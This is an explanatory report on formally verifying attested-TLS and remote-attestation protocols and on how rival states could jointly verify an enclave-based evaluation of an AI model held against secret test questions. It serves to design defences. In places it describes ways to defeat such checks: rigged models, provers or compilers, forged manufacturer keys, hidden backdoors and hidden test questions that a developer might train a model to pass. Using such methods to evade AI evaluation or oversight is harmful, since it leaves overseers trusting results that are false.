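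A 2021 study used ProVerif to find and correct several attacks on UAF. But its model represented TLS as a channel with an identifier, so it could not test whether the real binding values identify a connection. *Cryptographic Binding Should Not Be Optional* (Golaszewski, Sherman and colleagues, 2025) added TLS to the model and found that UAF's official bindings identify the client or the server, but not a specific session between them. An attacker can therefore take a challenge from its own session with a bank, get an honest client to sign it, and log in as that client.

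Golaszewski and colleagues carried out such an attack on eBay's open-source UAF server, which used no channel binding. The flaw closely resembles the relay attacks on attested TLS. Both symbolic studies were sound within the scope of their models, but only one model included the part that failed.

### Formulas that miss what the parties meant

Wi-Fi users want their traffic to stay private, but the proof of the handshake concerned the key. The ProVerif study of diversion attacks did not reveal the relay attacks because of a similar mismatch.

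The analyst often has to guess what the designers meant. The UAF documents state their goals informally, with names such as "parallel session resistance" and "forwarding resistance". Golaszewski and colleagues translated these into injective agreement on the session's context. This reading seems sensible, but no tool can confirm that it matches the designers' intent.

Readers who do not know ProVerif can still test the formulas by describing a bad outcome and asking which formula it would violate. For example, if the developer passes off an old score as new, the freshness query should fail.

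### Code that departs from the model

On 16 August 2026 Cocos AI published two advisories, each with a severity of 9.1. According to one of them, listed by Sardar and colleagues, the software could accept evidence on AMD SEV-SNP with nil, empty or omitted report data. That field holds the binder, so anyone who could get such evidence from a genuine enclave could present it on a different connection.

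In *TLS and TEEs*, the developers' description of the protocol includes a check of the report data. An analyst working from that description would have put the check in the model, and ProVerif might then have proved a property that the shipped code lacked.

A symbolic model could have caught this flaw, but only if the analyst had read the code and modeled both a client branch that accepts an empty field and an enclave that produces evidence with that field empty. Both are easy to add once someone knows they are needed. A test that removed each field from valid evidence in turn would probably have found the problem sooner.

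Code can also make a design flaw worse. *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) describes how a replayed third message made the client on Android 6 install an all-zero key. A model of the Wi-Fi standard would not contain that mistake.

### Reference values, randomness and certificates

A client compares the measurement in the evidence with an expected value, which in symbolic models is usually assumed to identify one program. Edgeless Systems' Contrast also relies on generated policies that specify which host requests software in the enclave should accept. According to an advisory of 24 August 2026, rated between 9.0 and 10.0, these policies did not detect all image substitutions. A host could therefore make the enclave run a container image that the client had not approved, presumably with evidence that still looked correct.

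Policies of this kind have failed in other ways. An earlier Contrast advisory, OSV's *GHSA-rh99-wc69-c255* (2026), describes a flaw that let a malicious process on the host write anywhere in the enclave's root filesystem. Huber (2026) reports in *CVE-2026-77176* that a host could exploit policies for the open-source project Kata Containers to mount content of its choice over sensitive locations.

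A typical symbolic model would miss all three flaws, because it represents approved software as a constant that nothing else can equal. An analyst could let the host choose the image and check whether the approved one always runs, but the tool would find the flaws only if the model reproduced the faulty rules for matching files and mounts. Program verification or testing of the policy generator is better suited to finding such flaws.

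Symbolic models also assume perfect random numbers. ProVerif's `new` and Tamarin's `Fr` always create values that nobody can guess, but AMD's flawed random-number instructions on Zen 5 may have produced guessable ones. Sardar and colleagues point out that the chip signs a binder without checking how the enclave generated the matching private key. Valid evidence can therefore accompany a guessable key. An enclave restored from an old snapshot could also repeat "random" values if the snapshot included its generator's state. A reveal rule covers guessable keys, because a guessable key is as bad as a stolen one, but repeated values need a separate rule.

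Finally, many models, including the one of Arm CCA, begin with the right manufacturer's key already in the client's hands.

### Timing, side channels and denial of service

Terms in a symbolic model have no size, and operations on them take no time. Even proofs about code may omit timing. Basin and colleagues describe a verified 2013 implementation of TLS 1.2 whose developers excluded timing attacks from the proof and acknowledged that ruling them out would require different tools.

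The usual queries also exclude denial of service, because a symbolic attacker may block every message and so no proof against it can show that r arrives. A host can withhold a bad score without violating any of the evaluation's trace properties.

### Computational proofs

Computational proofs replace the assumption of perfect cryptography with explicit ones. Messages are bit strings, and the attacker is any efficient algorithm that can use randomness. The proof is a reduction, which shows how to turn a successful attack on the protocol into an attack on one of its cryptographic components. Simplified, a result for attestation might read:

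> Pr[client accepts forged or replayed evidence] ≤ Pr[attacker forges a signature] + Pr[two inputs have the same hash] + Pr[a nonce repeats]

With random 256-bit nonces and 2⁴⁰ sessions, the last term is about 2⁻¹⁷⁷. The other two depend on the algorithms and the attacker's computing power. A basic symbolic model sets all three to zero.

In *Formally-verified Security against Forgery of Remote Attestation using SSProve*, Zain, Mähn and colleagues (2025) present what they believe is the first machine-checked proof of this kind for attestation. They use SSProve, a library for cryptographic proofs in the Rocq proof assistant. The proof compares a real system, in which the verifier runs the ordinary signature check, with an ideal one, in which the verifier also looks up whether the signer issued that signature on that message. If no attacker can tell the two systems apart, no attacker can forge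 evidence. Zain and colleagues reduce this claim about attestation to the same claim about digital signatures.

A strong definition of signature security requires that an attacker cannot even turn one valid signature into a different one on the same message. This could matter in an evaluation, because a party that detects duplicate receipts by their hash would mistake a receipt with an altered signature for a new one. A basic symbolic model represents a signature as a single term, sign(k, m), that nobody can alter, so the model leaves out this attack.

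The proof does not show that any particular signature algorithm is secure. Zain and colleagues could not prove this for the signature primitives in their framework. One likely obstacle is their definition, which requires the attacker's advantage to be exactly zero, but an attacker with unlimited time can forge any ordinary signature by trying every key. The result also does not cover relay attacks, in which the attacker forwards genuine evidence.

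### When symbolic results carry over

Computational soundness theorems state when a symbolic proof implies a computational one. Abadi and Rogaway proved an early example in 2000, for symmetric encryption and an attacker who only listens. They showed that if two messages look the same symbolically, real encryption also hides the difference, provided the encryption is strong enough and no key encrypts itself, directly or through a cycle of other keys.

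Later theorems allow an active attacker but add conditions. Typically, the encryption must withstand an attacker who can request decryptions of other messages, and recipients must be able to tell message types apart. The theorems are harder to extend to Diffie-Hellman and to keys that leak during a run. A ProVerif proof about attested TLS therefore does not automatically yield a computational proof, which someone has to write separately.

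Bhargavan, Blanchet and Kobeissi built a symbolic model of TLS 1.3 draft 18 in ProVerif and also used CryptoVerif to produce the first machine-checked cryptographic proof of the protocol, as Basin and colleagues recount.

*LURK-T* also contains both a cryptographic proof and a symbolic analysis, for different claims. The cryptographic proof shows that the protocol is secure with three parties. The symbolic analysis, done in ProVerif, checks that splitting the server in two preserves the guarantees of TLS 1.3, and also checks a property that ties the key to the attested enclave. The paper argues for formal proofs by citing Keyless SSL and mcTLS, similar designs that also changed who takes part in a TLS connection. Both had vulnerabilities that went unnoticed for lack of formal verification.

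A second proof adds less assurance if it relies on the same assumption as the first. Both of LURK-T's proofs assume a sound enclave, so a memory attack such as DDRop would undermine both. The paper describes this assumption as realistic, partly because the trusted code has only 3,800 lines, which its designers expect developers to verify formally.

### From a model to running code

Developers can narrow the gap between model and code in three ways:

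- *Write a verified implementation.* The 2013 version of TLS 1.2 covered both the handshake and the encryption of data, in the proof-oriented language F\*. A later project did the same for the part of TLS 1.3 that encrypts data. Developers then have to use this code instead of their existing library.
- *Extract a model from the code.* The refTLS project of 2017 included a JavaScript implementation, and its developers generated a ProVerif model from the protocol core.
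- *Generate both from one source*, as AutoTam does.

Work on the programming language Rust combines the first two. In 2025, Bhargavan, Hansen and colleagues presented Bert13, a TLS 1.3 library in Rust. Developers annotate the source code, and the translator hax converts it for several provers. F\* can check that the code parses messages correctly and does not crash, while ProVerif and SSProve can check the protocol's security. Zain and colleagues chose SSProve partly because hax could connect their proof to a Rust implementation of attestation.

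Extracting the model from the faulty client's code would have helped with the Cocos AI flaw, because the model would have contained the branch for missing report data even if no one had noticed it. The analyst still has to trust the translator, and extracted models usually replace cryptographic libraries with ideal versions.

With a reproducible build, a client can also confirm that the enclave is running the verified code. No such check covers the client's own software, which validates the evidence, so the developer and the evaluator should review their upload programs as carefully as f.

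### What attacks and proofs are worth

These gaps affect proofs much more than attacks. A reader has to consider everything the model omits before trusting a proof, but an engineer can check an attack by comparing each step of its trace with the specification. The attacker in the trace normally uses only operations that a real attacker also has, so the attack needs no soundness theorem. It can still be an artifact of a misplaced event or an unrealistic key leak, but a reader can usually find such an error in a trace of ten or twenty steps.

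Two cases support this. Cocos AI accepted the relay attack found with ProVerif, and Sardar presents Cocos AI's advisory and the resulting CVE as validation. For 5G phones, analysis with Tamarin revealed an error that could have led to one customer being charged for another's usage. Basin and colleagues report that the standards body fixed this and other flaws. It left one privacy flaw, a replay attack that can expose a user's identity, because the current design has no easy fix.

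A symbolic proof covers every possible execution of the protocol model, which no amount of testing can do. Ten simultaneous sessions of a four-message protocol can interleave in about 10³⁴ ways, even before the attacker changes a message. A proof in ProVerif or Tamarin covers all of these, along with any larger number of sessions and every message the attacker could build. If the correlation property holds for the application key, no relay attack of any length exists in the model, including those that nobody has thought of. The WPA2 proof was valuable because earlier patches had blocked the known attacks but failed against variants, whereas the Tamarin proof ruled out every variant within the model.

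### Ten questions to ask about a "verified" protocol

| Question | Worrying answer |
|---|---|
| Which versions of the specification and the software does the model describe? | An early draft, or no version number |
| Can outsiders rerun the proof? | No, the model files are private |
| What did the tool report for each query? | "No attack found", which could mean that it ran out of time |
| Can every participant finish an honest run in the model? | Nobody checked |
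| Which formula ties the evidence to the key that encrypts W and T? | None; the formulas cover only the secrecy of keys |
| Which keys can the attacker steal, and which goals may then fail? | No keys, or any leak excuses every failure |
| Which parts of the system does the model assume to be secure? | The TLS connection, with no separate proof for it |
| What does the real client do if a field in the evidence is empty or missing? | It skips the check, or nobody has tested it |
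| Who supplies the expected measurements, policies and manufacturer's keys? | The host, or a tool that nobody has reviewed |
| What covers repeated counters, weak randomness, timing and withheld results? | "The ProVerif proof" |

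## Writing and checking a specification jointly between rival states

A company that cannot judge a proof can hire an expert to ask these questions, but two rival states may not find an expert they both trust. Suppose state A has developed W, and an agreement allows wide deployment only of models that pass a test of whether they help build weapons of mass destruction. State B runs the test and keeps T secret so that A cannot train W to pass.

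Each state has reason to suspect everything the other supplies. State A's analysts could leave a rule out of their model so that ProVerif misses an attack. State A could also supply an altered copy of ProVerif that always prints "true", a compiler that adds hidden code to the enclave image, or a processor with a backdoor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that hardware designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users may all collude under one government's direction. Security analysis usually assumes that at least one of them can be trusted.

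A state that finds a flaw may gain by hiding it. The researchers who found the relay attacks told the vendors, but an intelligence agency might prefer to keep such an attack to itself and use it to read the other side's secrets.

### Nuclear warhead inspections

Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem since the late 1980s. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a real warhead before its owner dismantles it, but the radiation measurements that would show this also reveal the warhead's design. A device called an information barrier takes the measurements and displays only "pass" or "fail", much as the enclave releases only r.

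The host must be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that the host has not rigged it. A host that builds the device and controls the room can "design a machine that always gives you a green light", according to a remark quoted in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019). In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) report that almost thirty years of research had produced no device that satisfied both sides, and they attribute this to the complexity of the electronics. One prototype ran Windows XP, and several contained proprietary firmware.

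Rivals can do such work together. American and Soviet teams cooperated on nuclear verification during the Cold War (Harack, Trager and colleagues, *Verification for International AI Governance*, 2025). But the best-documented joint design comes from two allies, Norway and the United Kingdom, which began developing an information barrier in 2007 and describe it in *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015). The device tests whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes exceeds an agreed threshold. The team wrote its software in both Ada, a high-level language, and assembly code, which is close to the processor's own instructions, to learn which version would be easier to authenticate. They tested the device on plutonium in Scotland in 2012. In 2015, the two countries still called it a research tool and expected difficulties using it in real inspections.

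In a 2010 inspection exercise between Norway and the United Kingdom, Norwegian inspectors visited a British site that stood in for a fictional country's weapons laboratory. The hosts described the site ambiguously, and the two sides misunderstood each other about the purpose of a storage building. Security rules also kept the hosts from discussing how the warhead container was built, so the inspectors could not assess how well the seals and the radiation detector would work. They also knew too little about the building to rule out a faked measurement. The two countries concluded that the parties need clear definitions and a thorough joint design specification.

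Kütt and Glaser tried to make the hardware easier to trust. They built a prototype around the 6502, a 1970s processor with 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a current chip. Enthusiasts have mapped its entire circuit. Its designers could not have foreseen its use in warhead inspections, so a deliberate backdoor for that purpose is implausible. The prototype took two to three minutes to measure a radioactive source, and it clearly distinguished a reference source from one with a weak addition in 150 measurements of each. Kütt and Glaser had not yet shown how an inspector would confirm that a particular 6502 matches the original design, though they suggested X-ray microscopy or proof of the chip's age. Both sides would also have to trust the other electronics, such as the converter that digitizes the detector's signal.

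A processor this simple could not run a language model, but it might serve as the gate described earlier, which passes on one whole number from 0 to 1,000 at a fixed time. Both states could then inspect the part that limits what leaves the machine, even if they could not inspect the processor behind it.

### TLS 1.3 and formal analysis at the IETF

TLS 1.3 shows the value of checking a specification while its designers can still change it. Two teams modeled different drafts with different tools, and the Tamarin team's work strongly influenced the final draft, according to Basin and colleagues. The 5G standards body, by contrast, left one known privacy flaw in place.

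Neither TLS model described the final text of the standard. Two states that copied this approach would need to record which version each proof covers and decide whether later changes affect the proof.

The IETF's TLS working group now has a process, called FATT, in which a "formal analysis triage team" of specialists advises the group on whether a proposed change needs new analysis. The charter of SEAT, the IETF's attested-TLS group, commits the group to work with researchers on formal analysis "in parallel with the specification work", but does not make publication depend on a successful proof.

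At SEAT's November 2025 meeting, Sardar asked for a lightweight version of FATT, according to the IETF's minutes. Nancy Cam-Winget, one of the chairs, asked whether analysis should wait until the group had settled its use cases. Early analysis had already exposed serious flaws, which is a good reason not to wait. But participants also disagreed about the security goal. Jonathan Hoyland wanted a guarantee that an attacker would have to break both TLS and attestation to break the combination. Sardar called this unrealistic because a stolen attestation key "breaks everything". Rival states would have to settle such a disagreement before either could accept the other's proof.

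### A joint procedure

The following procedure combines these precedents with the methods from earlier sections. No states have tested it as a whole.

| Step | What it protects against | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree on the goals in prose | Proofs of two different properties | A goal that neither side thought of |
| 2. Write one specification with a public change log | Quiet edits, and analysis of different versions | A flaw in the agreed text |
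| 3. Have each side build its own model, preferably in a different tool | A rigged model or tool, and one team's mistakes | A false assumption that both teams share |
| 4. Exchange models and attack traces | Misreadings of the specification | A state hiding a flaw it has found |
| 5. Check the proofs with small independent checkers | A rigged or faulty verifier | An attack that the model leaves out |
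| 6. Build the enclave image on both sides | Code that one side adds during the build | Bugs in the source code, closed firmware and altered chips |
| 7. Reopen the analysis after any change | Reliance on an outdated proof | A change that nobody discloses |

The states should attach examples to the prose that describes their goals. They could write twenty short runs of the protocol and mark each as allowed or forbidden. In one forbidden run, B might end up with half of W, which a formula for weak secrecy would permit. Each side then writes its own formulas and confirms that they sort the examples correctly. For the goal "nothing beyond r", each example has to be a pair of runs.

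**Specification.** The text should describe each step only once. The 1981 standard for TCP, a basic internet protocol, showed one reply to a message in a diagram and a different reply in an example. Basin and colleagues note that the correction came in 1989. To prevent quiet edits, each entry in the change log can include a hash of the previous one, and both states can sign it:

> entry n = hash(entry n − 1) ‖ new text ‖ reason

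Neither state can then rewrite an old entry without invalidating all the later ones.

Before the two states exchange models, each publishes a hash of its own. This stops either side from copying the other's model or changing its own after seeing the other's. If one state uses ProVerif and the other uses Tamarin, a rigged copy of one tool does not affect the other. When the results differ, the analysts can follow the attack trace through the specification until they find the step that one model represents wrongly. But both models can be wrong in the same way. If both teams assume that the manufacturer certifies only honest machines, neither will find an attack that begins with a false certificate.

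If two rival states use the same protocol to evaluate each other's models, each has a reason to report the flaws it finds, because a flaw it hides could also expose its own model. The states could test each other's analysts by planting flaws in practice specifications, but this would measure the analysts' skill rather than their honesty, since they would know which specification was real.

Outside researchers offer better protection. Harack and colleagues suggest open development with bug bounties, since even great powers could miss something. Suppose A hides a flaw, B has a 60% chance of finding it, and three outside teams each have a 30% chance. If these chances are independent, the outside teams raise the probability that someone reports the flaw from 60% to 86%. But the bounties would need to be large. Baker and colleagues found that companies rarely offer more than $100,000 even for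 critical hardware flaws, and a secret way to read a rival's best model could be worth far more to an intelligence agency.

**Proof checkers.** Tamarin is a large program because it searches for proofs. Checking a finished proof is simpler, because the checker only has to confirm that each list of cases is complete and that every case ends in a contradiction. Tamarin can recheck its own saved proofs, but each state would want a checker it had written itself. Proof assistants such as Rocq already rely on a small core that checks every step. A separate checker for Tamarin would take more work because it would have to handle Diffie-Hellman algebra.

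Both states compile the approved source code and compare the hashes of the results. Matching hashes prove little if both used the same rigged compiler, which can insert hidden code even into new copies of itself. To test for this, each state can compile the compiler's source code with its own unrelated compiler, then use the resulting program to compile the same source again. If the build is reproducible and neither unrelated compiler is rigged, the two final programs should be identical. They could also be identical if both unrelated compilers contained the same hidden code, so a match doesn't rule that out.

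The client also needs expected measurements for firmware, but the hardware's designer may be on the other side. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides could produce these measurements together by emulating a correct startup inside a system that keeps each side's code private.

The states should agree in advance on which events reopen the analysis, such as a firmware update or a newly published hardware attack. A computer can rerun the saved proofs after each edit to the specification, but people still have to decide whether the model itself needs to change. A joint version of FATT could make that decision.

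### The manufacturer's country

The hardest objection to answer is that this work still depends on a signature from a company in one of a few countries. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American, and Arm is based in Britain. Suppose A is the United States and hosts the evaluation. If its government compelled Intel to certify a false attestation key, A could forge evidence for f and obtain T. Both states' proofs would still be correct, because their secrecy formulas exclude cases where the manufacturer's key has leaked.

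This also concerns states that are not American rivals. *Confidential Computing and Digital Sovereignty* (Sardar, 2026) gives Europe's reliance on foreign chip manufacturers as one reason to set up a research group on the subject.

Inspecting the chips helps only a little. According to Harack and colleagues, no known method can image the tens of billions of transistors in a leading chip without destroying it, or prove that two such chips are identical. Baker and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful, and suggest taking apart a random sample of chips and perhaps scanning only the security module.

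Sampling seems better suited to a single evaluation than to a whole data center, where one altered chip might expose many others. Suppose 10 of 1,000 chips have a backdoor. Taking 50 apart would find at least one only about 40% of the time. But if the states then chose one of the remaining chips at random for the evaluation, the chance that it was backdoored would be only about 1%. This assumes that a scan can recognize a backdoor. Sampling also offers no protection against a false certificate, which does not require an altered chip.

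The main studies of AI agreements express doubt that current enclaves could withstand attack by a state. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected basic enclaves that run only mutually approved evaluation code to be available soon, but warned that existing AI chips might not be secure enough. Harack and colleagues based one of their two main approaches on enclaves, but accepted that a state with strong cyber capabilities might find exploitable flaws. Baker and colleagues cited Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and related security technologies. All three studies predate TEE.fail, DDRop and Mior, which make their caution look justified.

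### Alternatives to a single foreign manufacturer

Baker and colleagues list Huawei among the companies that have built or announced a form of confidential computing for AI chips. If the enclave were Chinese, China would control its root key. But that would only reverse the problem, because the United States would then have to trust evidence that China could forge.

The states could instead run f on both an American and a Chinese machine and require matching results. As the analysis of leaked keys showed, this makes a result harder to forge but gives an attacker two places to steal W and T. Two suppliers would be more useful for the gate. If r had to pass through an American gate and then a Chinese one, each enforcing the same limits, a backdoor in one gate would not be enough to let extra data through.

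Rival states could realistically build simple parts of this kind together. Harack and colleagues think that separate verification devices could use older manufacturing methods and might take as little as several months of focused work. They regard jointly producing leading AI chips as an open problem, partly because companies and governments guard the designs closely. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) also warns that developing verification hardware could require sharing sensitive knowledge with a rival.

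States could limit that sharing by attaching a separate device to the AI chip without modifying the chip itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a fully open-source mechanism that would act as a trusted third party between states. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an agreement in which chip-producing states add this mechanism to a significant fraction of their data-center AI chips. They would use it to verify compliance, and a state that broke the rules would face retaliation by other means.

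The most promising option for a state evaluation is probably the neutral data center that Harack and colleagues propose, which the states would build, maintain and secure together. Guards from both sides could watch the machine from the day it arrived, which would make an attack like DDRop much harder. The manufacturer's signature would then be only one of several checks. If the room blocked radio signals and all outgoing data passed through the two gates, even a processor with a backdoor would have few ways to send out W or T. The states would still have to agree on a location, because whoever controlled the territory could seize the machine.

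Such a site would take time to build, and Scher and Thiergart include mutually trusted data centers among the projects that need an early start. Waiting for a treaty before starting work could be a mistake. Harack and colleagues note that work on the equipment used to check Soviet missiles leaving a factory began years before the 1987 treaty that relied on it.

### Whether any states have begun

As of early December 2026, no two states are publicly known to have written and checked such a specification together. In *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the UN Scientific Advisory Board calls for trusted and confidential ways to verify claims about advanced AI, but the brief does not represent the UN's official position. Baker and colleagues found that most of the technical problems on their list were receiving little or no work in early 2025. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust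 AI Compute Verification* describes a more specific proposal, a system that rival states could add to existing hardware, but it is a working draft, and Cankaya asks specialists to find its mistakes.

Engineers have gone further than governments in working together. Sardar's co-authors on papers and IETF drafts include people from Huawei, China Mobile, Intel and IBM. They do not represent their countries, but their work on attested TLS could supply the channel for a joint specification.

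Governments could make a first attempt without using any secrets. The first British-Norwegian device detected cobalt-60 in place of warhead material. Two states could similarly rehearse all seven steps with an openly available model and published test questions, and find out where their teams interpret the same sentence differently before either side has anything at risk.
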